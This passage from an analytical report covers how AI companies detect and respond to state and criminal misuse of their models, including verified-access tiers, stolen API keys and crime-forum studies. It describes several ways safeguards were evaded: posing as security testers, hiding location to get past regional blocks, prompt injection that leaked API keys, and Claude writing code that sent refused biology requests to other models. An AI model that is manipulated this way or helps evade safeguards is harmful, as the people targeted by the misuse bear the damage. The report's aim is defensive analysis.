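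The companies also have a commercial interest in how they present their findings, because an alarming report that a model can do the work of a hacking team also advertises the model. Anthropic ended its account of GTG-1002 by urging security teams to use AI for defence. Its first announcement said that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic soon corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which outsiders could not have done without access to the logs.

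None of this suggests that the companies invented these operations. Google and Microsoft have found similar activity by other means, and Anthropic admits unflattering facts, such as how easily the GTG-1002 operators deceived Claude. The general account of states using AI to automate espionage is well supported, but the public evidence for the attributions and percentages is much weaker.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* argues that AI companies should report threats routinely, as social media companies do. Regular figures would show much more than selected cases. A company could publish how many accounts it links to states each quarter, how many it found without outside help, and how many banned operators it caught again. It could also let a few independent researchers confidentially examine the evidence for its attributions.

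### Banning at once or watching for longer

Monitoring, unlike refusal, lets a company choose when to act against a spy. An immediate ban stops the harm the company can see, but the company learns little about the spy's other accounts, victims and plans. If it waits, it may be able to warn many more people, but its product continues to help the spy in the meantime.

It is worth watching for another day if

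*V* > (1 − *s*) × *H*

where *V* is the harm the company can prevent with what it learns that day, *H* is the harm the actor does with the account in a day, and *s* is the share of that harm the actor would still do after a ban, by using something else.

Suppose a state group does $1 million of harm a day and would still do 80 per cent of it with another model. Each day the company delays a ban then costs $200,000. If the company learns enough on the first day to warn two organisations and save each of them $300,000, it should keep watching. If it learns only enough on the tenth day to save $50,000, it should ban the group. Suppose instead that a fraudster does the same daily harm but could do only 10 per cent of it without the account. Each day's delay then costs $900,000, so the company should ban the fraudster at once, even if it would learn just as much by waiting.

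The case for watching is stronger when a ban would achieve less, so states are better candidates for watching than most criminals. But the company has to guess *s*, and a security team that finds an investigation fascinating may guess too high. The formula also ignores who bears the harm. People harmed during the extra days of watching never agreed to suffer for others' benefit, and a private company lacks the legal authority under which a police force or an intelligence agency might make that decision.

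The choice between banning an account and watching it should depend mostly on what the account is doing. A user who asks for help with reports to a superior gains very little from the model and reveals a lot, so watching does little harm. If OpenAI had banned the Chinese user over the refused plan alone, it would have lost any reports that came later. When a model is breaking into networks, as in GTG-1002, each day can add another victim, and the company should at least block the attack. Anthropic compromised in that case. It kept investigating for ten days but banned each account as it found it. The early bans limited the damage but may also have warned the group to hide its remaining accounts.

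Warning the victims can have the same drawback, because an intruder who sees an organisation change all its passwords can tell that somebody has noticed. The company can reduce this problem by preparing the warnings while it investigates, then sending them at the same time as it closes the accounts. A delay of hours or a few days is reasonable, but a delay of weeks is hard to defend while intruders are copying a victim's files.

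Publishing also loses investigators a source of information. Now that OpenAI has described how operators exposed themselves through the reports they wrote with ChatGPT, more careful services will tell their staff to write reports without it.

### Indictments, sanctions and exposure

Governments can act on what the companies find by charging the hackers, sanctioning them and their employers, or naming the state responsible. There is little research on whether this deters states, partly because the hacking is secret. After a public accusation, defenders look harder for the accused group and detect more of its attacks, but the group may also change its tools, which makes its attacks harder to detect. The number of detected attacks can therefore rise or fall even if the amount of spying stays the same.

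China provides the most promising example. In May 2014, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In September 2015, after the American government threatened sanctions, the two countries agreed not to steal trade secrets to benefit their own firms. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that successful break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye thought military and political reforms within China had contributed to it along with American pressure. It also described the remaining attacks as more focused.

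The improvement did not last. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, and the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams judged that the strategy of indicting Chinese hackers had failed. The agreement covered only commercial theft. Neither government had promised to stop spying on the other's officials, which states generally regard as normal and are much less willing to give up.

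Russia offers weaker evidence that deterrence works. In April 2021, the United States blamed the SVR for a large espionage campaign that had spread through SolarWinds, an American software supplier, and responded with sanctions and the expulsion of ten diplomats. Less than three years later, Midnight Blizzard, the group responsible, broke into the email of senior Microsoft staff. If Anthropic's attribution of GTG-20006 is right, the same group was still active in 2026. It might have done more without the sanctions, but they did not stop it.

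Exposing a state's operation can hinder it even when it doesn't deter the state. Once investigators publish a group's servers and malware, other organisations can block them and the group has to replace them. AI makes replacing them easier, as GTG-20006 showed, so this benefit will probably shrink. The benefit of tracing a false story to its source may last longer, because it is hard to use software to restore the credibility of a fake research centre that journalists have identified as Russian.

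Punishment is more likely to work against the people states hire. In July 2025, Italian police arrested a Chinese man in Milan at the request of the United States, which accuses him of hacking for the Chinese government while he worked for a private company. Prosecutors link him to Hafnium, a group that attacked thousands of email servers in 2021. The news site The Record reported in October 2026 that the United States was offering a $10 million reward in connection with another alleged member. An indictment can prevent a contractor from travelling or working abroad even if it never leads to a trial.

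The undergraduates in GTG-10007 had even more of their careers ahead of them. Warnings seem to have discouraged some beginners from buying DDoS attacks, and telling these students that investigators knew their names might have had a similar effect. But one of them was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, where a record of breaking into foreign systems could be an advantage.

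## Verified access: state-linked laboratories, cyber defenders and stolen accounts

With verified access, a company asks who a user is and why they need a capability before providing it. Bans, warnings and indictments come after the company has helped someone it would rather have turned away. Anthropic bases much of its argument for verified access in biology on five cases from its September 2026 report, in which professional researchers used Claude for work that could lead to medicines or to weapons.

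### Five biology cases

Anthropic withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of them intended harm. All five got around its ban on users in certain regions, and several worked for state-supported programmes.

| Research | Route to Claude | What the classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a virus new, possibly dangerous properties | A research platform that hid where its users were | Blocked the request |
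| Adapting an animal virus to mammals | A rented American server | Blocked the work on stronger models |
| Studying how a family of viruses evades the immune system | A reseller's account with more than a dozen customers | Let it through |
| Designing compounds based on animal venoms | Evasion of the regional block | Largely let it through |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | Evasion of the regional block | Largely let it through |

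In the first case, in May 2026, the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that a military institute would host. Anthropic investigated and found a much larger operation, a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, at civilian and military institutions. The platform used a *zero data retention* service, under which the AI company does not keep its customers' conversations. When Claude refused a request, the platform could also send it to another company's model.

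Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the networks that disguised their location. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions opened under new identities. The platform then began sending biology requests directly to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the operator described the task as reducing excessive refusals. The research continued, and Claude helped edit its results.

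The second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan experiments and analyse data. Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic judged the models' help to be mostly clerical. The company was assessing its own product, but its judgement is plausible because neither model could do biology at an expert's level.

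In the third case, Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifier let this through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same findings could help someone preserve or strengthen it. The last two projects mostly had medical aims, such as new painkillers, although one researcher told Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in progress reports.

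### Why experts are hard to filter

Anthropic had designed the classifier mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, so it worked as intended in the last two cases. A stricter one would also have blocked research on painkillers. Anthropic concludes that in highly technical areas like these, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm".

Experts' narrow questions reveal little about the purpose of their work, and the experts may not know that purpose themselves. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of scientists to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed their work was basic or defensive research.

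Anthropic thinks the most advanced biological capabilities are safe to offer only to verified users. It now has a Life Sciences Verification Program that gives approved researchers access to its strongest biology model. OpenAI has a similar scheme, which requires applicants to have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission.

But the researchers in the five cases were working scientists, and at least some could probably have produced genuine credentials. Studying viruses also fits the mission of a state virology institute. An identity check would have excluded these researchers mainly because of where they worked. Anthropic's figures suggest that this is a crude test. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, the company found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

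A better justification for verification is that it makes bans last. The platform's operator could return with just a new email address and payment method, but a laboratory cannot easily acquire a new legal name, staff and publication record. A company that knows which laboratory it is dealing with can also monitor all of its requests together. These advantages are small if the laboratory can take its refused requests to a competitor, as the platform did, so the leading companies need similar rules.

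### How verified access works in cybersecurity

Verified access has developed furthest in cybersecurity, where defenders routinely have to attack their own systems to find weak points. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the project began with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, and Anthropic added 150 more in June.

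When it announced that expansion, Anthropic said it did not have safeguards good enough to prevent misuse of such a model's hacking abilities while still allowing useful work, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later, it released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the public, blocked some risky requests in cybersecurity and biology and passed them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, for approved organisations, lacked some of those blocks. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic knew Fable would also turn away some legitimate security work. The split let the public use a very capable model for almost everything else.

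A separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, had let approved security teams use Anthropic's other models with fewer blocks. In October Anthropic merged the two schemes into one with three tiers, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it adds | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
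|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing attack tools | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids; research on the most severe techniques | 25 | None |

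Individuals prove their identity with an official photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs a recognised accreditation or a public record of finding flaws. A smaller firm without either can show that it registered at least a year ago, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for clients. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the top tier.

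Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a professional hacker is still subject to the same biology classifier as everyone else. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data are forbidden in every tier. By default, Anthropic keeps the conversations and has people review those its automated systems flag. Anthropic can withdraw access at any time. Users need separate permission to do security work for clients or to build the model into a product for them.

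OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, and Daybreak Red is for authorised test attacks and research on software flaws. The tiers also cover different models. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, for example, but only Red reduces them on the newer and stronger GPT-6.2 Astra. Red also includes special cybersecurity models, although the most advanced, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval.

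Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to OpenAI, they must be at least 18, have a paid plan and sign in with a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they must also pass a government ID check. OpenAI forbids all users to resell or share their access, and some safeguards remain even in Red. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says these checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

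### A month on stolen keys

An attacker can also impersonate someone who has already passed the checks. Customers often connect their software to an AI model with an *API key*, a code that works much like a password. Anyone who steals the key can use the model for free, with requests that appear to come from the customer, and can also sell the key.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 attacked European political parties, news organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist ran the campaign alone for a month, using only stolen keys. The hacktivist wrote a program that searched published software packages for keys developers had left in them by mistake, tested each one and switched between those that worked. This mixed the attacker's requests with the real owners' traffic.

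The hacktivist got into the systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. AI agents copied about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Claude also helped the hacktivist exploit a previously unknown flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites, to break into at least four sites. The hacktivist then combined the stolen data with earlier leaks to build a dark-web search service where anyone could look up people connected with the targeted movement by name.

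The keys belonged to genuine customers, so checking passports at sign-up would not have prevented this. The useful protections make a stolen key expire quickly or work in fewer places. Anthropic currently requires organisations in its programme to replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, even the lowest tier will no longer allow long-lived keys, and Anthropic recommends a system that issues temporary credentials automatically. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses the customer has registered.

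Suppose a thief wants 30 days of access and every key lasts seven days. A key stolen at a random moment works for another 3.5 days on average, so the thief needs about nine keys, used one after another. If only one exposed key in 200 came with reduced safeguards, the thief would have to find about 1,800 keys to get 30 days of access with reduced safeguards. In practice it would be harder still, because a key left in a published file may sit there for months before anyone finds it, and by then it would have expired.

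Verified access also makes ordinary customers' keys less valuable to hackers. Anthropic's general models now block most cybersecurity work, so a thief with one of these keys gets much less help with an attack. The most valuable keys belong to a smaller number of organisations, which have agreed to protect them better.

### The hunt for a pre-release model

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group or individual, sought technology that Anthropic had so far released only to a small group. The actor had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies, and had sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. It then compromised an AI supplier that tested models automatically. It hid malicious instructions in the material under test, which caused the supplier's system to reveal API keys for several companies' models.

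The actor immediately began using those keys for further attacks. It tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies over roughly four days, hoping to reach a pre-release version of Claude. It made more than a dozen kinds of attempt, and all of them failed.

This is encouraging evidence for limiting access to a few well-guarded places, since the same actor had easily obtained ordinary keys. But another group succeeded where GTG-50020 failed. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group had reached Mythos Preview, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also guessed the model's location using information that other hackers had stolen from a training company. It had reportedly used the model since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published. Anthropic said it was investigating.

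If Bloomberg's account is right, the insider's position helped more than GTG-50020's technical skill did. It also means that, for some time, Anthropic either did not notice the group or failed to remove it.

GTG-50020 had also developed ways to defeat identity checks at other companies. It sent people to a fake verification page that passed everything they entered to the real one. As the victims completed the real check, the actor copied their documents and took over the resulting session. A physical security key can stop this kind of interception at sign-in, because it responds only to the real site's address.

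Even a security key does not protect someone whose computer has malware, since the malware can steal a session after the owner has signed in. In August, Anthropic began locking users out of their accounts because malware had stolen their sessions (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*).

Resellers buy and sell stolen accounts. One group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly gave its customers a different model. Its software also stole their Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. An attacker could then use the identity of a customer who had bought from the group to avoid an identity check.

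### Who the tiers keep out

The higher tiers should keep out novices, who have no certified colleagues or record of finding flaws. A casual fraudster might borrow an ID, but has little reason to when ordinary or downloaded models are good enough. Applying would also give the company a name to pass to the police.

States are harder to exclude. An intelligence service can set up a security firm in a permitted country, register it, hire two certified testers and wait a year. The fake research centre that Russian operators ran in Latin America took a similar effort. Anthropic publishes the evidence it accepts, which helps honest small firms prepare applications but also lets a spy service learn what to arrange. OpenAI does not explain the checks behind a rejection, so spy services learn less, but honest applicants have to guess why they were rejected.

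A state can also recruit someone at a firm that has already passed verification. In the two higher tiers, Anthropic requires organisations to confirm that they carry out background checks, but these are little help against someone who changes sides later. Verification does make insiders easier to monitor, since reviewers can compare what an employee does with the work the organisation described in its application.

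The risk grows with the number of people approved. If each has a chance *p* per year of turning malicious or losing control of their access, the chance of at least one such failure among *N* people is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

Suppose *p* is 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one failure a year is about 5 per cent if 20 organisations each have 25 approved users, and about 78 per cent if 200 organisations each have 75. It therefore makes sense to approve fewer users for more dangerous capabilities, and a company that expands a tier should expect failures and have the monitoring to catch them.

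The record so far is good but short. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models in the cases it disrupted up to August 2026. For most of that period, Fable did not exist and only selected organisations could use Mythos. Attackers were also doing well enough with older models. Wider access will test this record more thoroughly.

### Researchers without an institution

Access tiers exclude some defenders. Many independent researchers make a living by finding and reporting flaws for rewards, and writing a working attack is often the only way to prove that a flaw matters. Neither company lets them apply for the tier designed for offensive work. In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can seriously hinder some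 legitimate life science researchers.

Axios describes verified access as creating a new centre of power, since AI companies now help decide which security firms can use the best tools. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. AI companies also make money from approved users, so they could be tempted to favour large customers over small ones that need the help more.

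The lowest tier of verified access is fairly easy to enter. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026), van de Meer, a German-language technology blogger, describes going through the whole application process on the same day that a classifier interrupted a session with Claude. But approval does not always last. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after a technical error in its own verification process, and they had to reapply with no guarantee of success.

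Another approach is to give defenders the model's findings without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from letting users instruct a model directly. A product that returns only a list of flaws and suggested repairs is much less useful to an attacker. Anthropic has put Mythos into a scanning tool for business customers and is working with security companies to add it to their tools. It has also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. In October, Anthropic (2026) added free, regular scans of open-source projects.

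This works well for a volunteer who maintains a widely used program and mainly wants to know what to fix. It may even be better than direct access, because experts Todd cites think the main bottleneck is now repairing flaws rather than finding them. It helps independent researchers much less, because their work depends on trying ideas that a scanning tool's designers did not think of. Companies could help by letting individuals with a long record of responsible reports apply for more access, perhaps for one project at a time.

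### Countries that depend on Washington

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, on national security grounds. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company then restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. A foreign hospital or power company that relied on these models would have lost access overnight, regardless of the checks it had passed.

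Smaller countries may also find it harder to qualify. Some of the accreditations on Anthropic's list come from British or American government schemes, although others are international. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Criminals with stolen keys can ignore these limits, so they may sometimes have better tools than the defenders of the country they are attacking.

The June expansion of Glasswing covered more than fifteen countries, and Anthropic plans to add more organisations overseas. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also reportedly received access. That helps their member countries, but most countries belong to neither NATO nor the EU. A company could ask national cybersecurity agencies to vouch for local applicants whose documents it cannot judge. But it cannot promise that Washington will not intervene again, so other governments have a good reason to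 keep an open-weight model available for their defenders, even a weaker one.

### What verified users give up

*Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French technology site LeMagIT, reports that security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without their usual filters. By default, Mythos users must let Anthropic keep their conversations for 30 days. A security firm's conversations may include details of unpatched flaws, so anyone who stole them could learn how to attack many of the firm's clients.

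Governments might also want to see the retained data. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, from the consultancy Forrester, notes that the 30-day retention period matches the one in a White House framework under which companies can voluntarily share new models with the government before release. Forrester concludes that customers now have to consider whether the government might see their data, as well as safety monitoring. The match does not show that the government reads anyone's conversations, but a foreign company may not want to take the risk.

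The first biology case shows why Anthropic wants the records. The platform's operator hid what its customers were doing by using a service that did not retain data. If a company unlocks dangerous abilities and keeps no record of their use, it relies almost entirely on having approved the right people.

Anthropic is developing a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which automated checks run on records that stay in storage the customer controls. It was not yet generally available in early December 2026. In the meantime, some organisations that already had an exemption from data retention can keep it, even for Mythos 5.2. These customers may well be trustworthy, but they are using the strongest hacking model under the weakest monitoring, so Anthropic should move them to the new system first.

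## Does skill still separate the actor types? Banned accounts and crime forums compared

Most users never apply for verified access, so an AI company has to judge them mainly by what they do with its model. Skill used to be a helpful clue. According to CyberScoop, investigators long took a sophisticated break-in as a sign of a state and a crude one as a sign of an amateur or petty criminal. If AI lets beginners work like professionals, skill becomes a much weaker clue, and a company may choose a response suited to the wrong kind of actor.

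Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether skill still separates the actor types. Anthropic analysed accounts it had banned for hacking and found that a user's skill was a poor guide to the danger they posed. Three British academics read crime forums and found that AI mostly helps people who already have skills.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only accounts with enough recorded activity to compare against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. The accounts used 482 different techniques in 13,873 recorded actions.

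Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100. Guru and colleagues calculate it by adding three parts: how threatening the actor is, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how large the actual or possible impact is. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors instead, as Singer did with intent and capability, because an attack fails if any factor is missing.

Guru and colleagues wanted to find accounts that deserve attention even when one factor is absent or unclear. One of their examples is a beginner who accidentally produces a self-spreading attack program while experimenting with a coding agent. In a simplified version where each factor is worth up to 10 points, this user might get 0 for intent, 9 for the model's help and 9 for possible impact. Adding the scores gives 18 out of 30, which is probably enough for a review, whereas multiplying them gives 0, so nobody would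 look at the account. Adding also lets reviewers notice someone who has written working malware but has no known victim yet.

However, the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It is a sensible way to choose which accounts to review, but a poor basis for punishing anyone, because a person with no bad intent can score quite highly.

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Most accounts were low-risk in the first period and medium-risk in the second. Guru and colleagues think the share rose mainly because more users were asking for help operating inside networks they had already entered. They accept that better detection may also have contributed.

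Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues took skill out of the total to avoid comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of 0.28 with what remained. Differences in skill therefore explain only about 8 per cent of the variation in the other parts. The number of techniques an actor used was no better a guide, and it also had little to do with skill. The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

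The stage of the attack was more informative. Two-thirds of the actors used Claude to write malware, which is preparatory work. Only 54 used it for *lateral movement*, or spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Part of that gap may come from the scoring method, which seems to give extra weight to such activities.

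*Orchestration* set the most dangerous actors apart. They built software around the model so that AI agents could carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human input. GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors each used.

That is one striking case, and orchestration is not the same as harm. Anthropic notes in its September 2026 report that a human directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, and that anyone can now download ready-made attack software such as PentAGI, which provides much of what GTG-1002 had to build. Orchestration may therefore soon be as common as malware writing is now.

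The September report also claims more broadly that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Its evidence is that a lone hacktivist, the ShinyHunters extortion ring and a suspected Russian spy operation all used AI agents in similar ways to attack many victims. But Anthropic picked these cases because they were unusual. The study of 832 accounts does not settle this either, because it compares skill with risk, not states with criminals or amateurs.

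Even if the claim is right, investigators still have other clues, such as an operator's language and choice of targets.

### What people say on crime forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied people who discuss cybercrime in public. (Collier and Thomas also worked on the research into DDoS-for-hire sites.) The title refers to two possible futures. In a "stand-alone complex", one person with AI agents can do the work of a criminal gang. In "vibercrime", criminals use AI coding assistants, but their business stays much the same.

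The researchers searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels for words related to AI. They kept discussions that began after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which left 97,895 threads up to December 2025. Software sorted these by topic, and the researchers read about 3,200 closely: 300 chosen at random, 300 spread across the topics, and about 2,600 that a language model had picked as relevant to AI-assisted coding.

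Coding was far less common in the random samples than other uses of AI, such as filling spam websites with text. The language model had found long, detailed discussions of coding, which on their own would have made coding look like the main use of AI on the forums.

Experienced programmers reported that AI saved them time on ordinary tasks, much as searching the web for code had before. Beginners gained little because they did not know what to ask for or which part of a program had failed. When one forum member posted a method for disguising malware with the Chinese model DeepSeek, another replied that such work would make a security analyst's job very easy.

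Beginners also had less use for AI than outsiders might expect, partly because forums already offer ready-made attack programs and services such as DDoS-for-hire. Many newcomers want company and status as well as knowledge, and a chatbot cannot give them a reputation among other hackers.

"Dark AI" models, which sellers advertise as having no restrictions, attracted great interest, but the researchers found no convincing account of a beginner succeeding with one. The makers of one such product withdrew it and admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

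AI made more difference to schemes that depend on volume, such as spam websites, fake social media accounts and some romance scams. But spam website operators complained of falling revenue, which they blamed on people using chatbots and Google's AI summaries instead of visiting sites.

Hughes and colleagues were surprised by how well *guardrails* (refusals and other restrictions on a model) seemed to work. By late 2024, forum members complained that *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round a model's refusals, were hard to find and stopped working within days. Many turned to downloaded models, which they found slower and less useful. In 2023 one seller charged $1 each for fake nude pictures of real women, which nobody would pay if every image model made them on request. The researchers suggest tracking such prices to measure how well guardrails work.

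They later extended their data to July 2026 and read another 575 threads. Forum members began using Claude widely for coding in January, but beginners still complained that they could not produce anything useful. Members used AI agents mostly for dull administrative work.

The main weakness of this study is that successful criminals may keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues answer that when a method works, forum members usually start selling tools and guides for it, and the researchers found no such market. That is a good argument about methods that spread widely, but it is less persuasive about a small group that finds something profitable and doesn't want to share it.

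Another forum study supports part of their account. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, collected about 373,000 posts and comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark web forum. Of the 1,102 that mentioned AI, 62 per cent came from the hacking community, while the communities for attacking banks and laundering money produced eight in total. People can use AI without mentioning it, but there is no sign in these figures that it has replaced the specialists who turn stolen data into money. About 72 per cent of users took part in only one stage of fraud, though many of them posted only once or twice.

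### How both studies could be right

The two studies looked at different people. Guru and colleagues studied only people whom Anthropic had caught misusing Claude and who had done enough to analyse, so their sample would rarely include a beginner who gave up after a few useless answers. Hughes and colleagues saw many such failures, but they left out states and serious organised crime and could not observe private groups.

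Timing explains less of the disagreement because the updated forum data cover the whole period of the bans. However, the researchers read far fewer threads from 2026 than from earlier years.

The studies also cover different questions. AI could help experts more than beginners and still make it harder to tell who carried out an attack. Suppose 5,000 beginners and 100 professionals each attempt a break-in. Without AI, 1 per cent of the beginners and 40 per cent of the professionals succeed, or 50 beginners and 40 professionals. With AI, the success rates rise to 5 and 80 per cent, or 250 beginners and 80 professionals.

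Each professional has gained far more than each beginner, and 95 per cent of beginners still fail, so a forum would be full of beginners' complaints. Yet the professionals' share of successful break-ins has fallen from 44 to 24 per cent, so an investigator who sees a competent attack should be less confident that a professional was behind it.

Nobody has measured the real success rates, but at least one case fits this pattern. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) describes how a small group with some security knowledge but no state backing used Claude and ChatGPT to help steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records. The group got past the models' refusals by posing as security testers, as GTG-1002 had done.

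The two groups were probably using different tricks, which would explain why that case seems to contradict the forum members' complaints about guardrails. AI companies soon see a jailbreak that someone posts on a forum, and they can block it. A plausible story told in a private conversation is much harder to block because honest security testers tell the same one. Guardrails can therefore frustrate people who copy methods from a forum while doing little to stop people who invent their own.

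The two studies' findings are closer on what attackers do with AI. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual review of security breaches, used an earlier version of Anthropic's data, covering 793 actors. Fewer than 2.5 per cent of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, according to TechTarget. Verizon concluded that attackers were mainly using AI to automate and scale up methods that defenders already knew how to detect. CGTN (2026) reports that Verizon warned that this assessment might already be out of date, and that the data did not cover Anthropic's Mythos model.

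On this evidence, AI has probably made some determined amateurs much more dangerous without turning most beginners into capable hackers. Skill still helps predict who will succeed, but the skill shown in an attack is now a weaker clue to who carried it out.

### What data would settle it

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a model's abilities alone cannot show how dangerous it is, because criminals may not adopt it or may face other obstacles. Their example is phishing. ChatGPT made convincing emails very easy to write, but the FBI saw no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, perhaps because writing the email had never been the difficult part.

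The most direct test would be an experiment like Active Site's laboratory trial. Researchers could recruit beginners and experienced security testers, randomly give half of each group an AI agent, and ask everyone to break into a practice network. Anthropic's claim would look much stronger if beginners with AI did about as well as experienced people without it, while the forum study's would look much stronger if AI hardly helped beginners. The trial would need to be repeated regularly, since results from last year's models could badly understate what beginners can do now.

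Anthropic could also study a random sample of all accounts that its systems flagged for hacking, including those whose users made no progress, instead of choosing banned accounts with plenty of detail. It could then publish how far users at each skill level got. Where possible, it would need evidence of skill from outside the conversations, because a good model can make an unskilled user's work look expert.

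Police records would show what happened in real attacks. Investigators often learn a suspect's education, previous jobs and earlier offences. If AI has closed the skill gap, the share of serious break-ins by people with no previous experience should have risen since 2025. The police mostly catch careless offenders, but a large change would still be visible if that bias stayed fairly steady.

### Are motives blurring too?

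Anthropic's September report concludes that intent is now the main difference between states and other hackers. Intent still separates them quite well across breaches as a whole. Verizon finds that criminals mostly want money, while state-affiliated groups, which appear in nearly 15 per cent of breaches, mostly want secrets.

The actor types are harder to separate among some younger online groups. Neves of Moonshot, an organisation that tracks online extremism, describes a loose network called the Com, which includes cybercriminals as well as 764, a group that blackmails victims with sexual images. Some members of Scattered Spider and LAPSUS$, two well-known hacking groups, also belong to groups that promote violence for its own sake. A guide that circulated in one extremist channel in March 2026 covered bombs and mass shootings alongside password theft and DDoS attacks.

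These groups also share tools. Neves found an AI product for *doxxing* advertised in extremist channels. Doxxing means publishing someone's private details so that others can harass them. The product's website looks like an ordinary software company's, with several subscription levels, but an earlier version listed the administrator of a sexual blackmail channel as a contact. Another advert was for an AI assistant that would search databases for "victims".

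An advert does not show that a product works or that anyone uses it. Most of the dark AI on the crime forums was disappointing, and the advertised tools may be too. Neves also finds that extremists remain well behind cybercriminals in their use of AI. There is stronger evidence that the two groups share members than that AI skills have passed from one to the other.

Shared membership still creates a problem for AI companies, which, Neves points out, tend to have separate teams for cybercrime and extremism. Suppose one account asks for help sorting stolen passwords, then finding a teenager's home address, then writing messages that urge the teenager to self-harm. A cybercrime team might treat the user as a thief and close the account, while a team that deals with violence might treat the case as an emergency and call the police. If only the cybercrime team handles the case, the company bans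 the user but the teenager remains in danger.

Neves wants companies to report on cases that cross this boundary and to share more information with each other and with governments. A company could start by letting both teams see an account's whole history and making one person responsible for the decision.

### Sorting by behaviour

If a company cannot reliably tell who a user is, it should base its first response on what the account is doing. For ordinary crime, Cornish and Clarke similarly recommended starting with the offence instead of the type of offender. The table below shows how this could work.

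| What the account is doing | First response | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question that attackers and defenders both ask | Answer or refuse according to the possible harm | Verified access for that kind of work |
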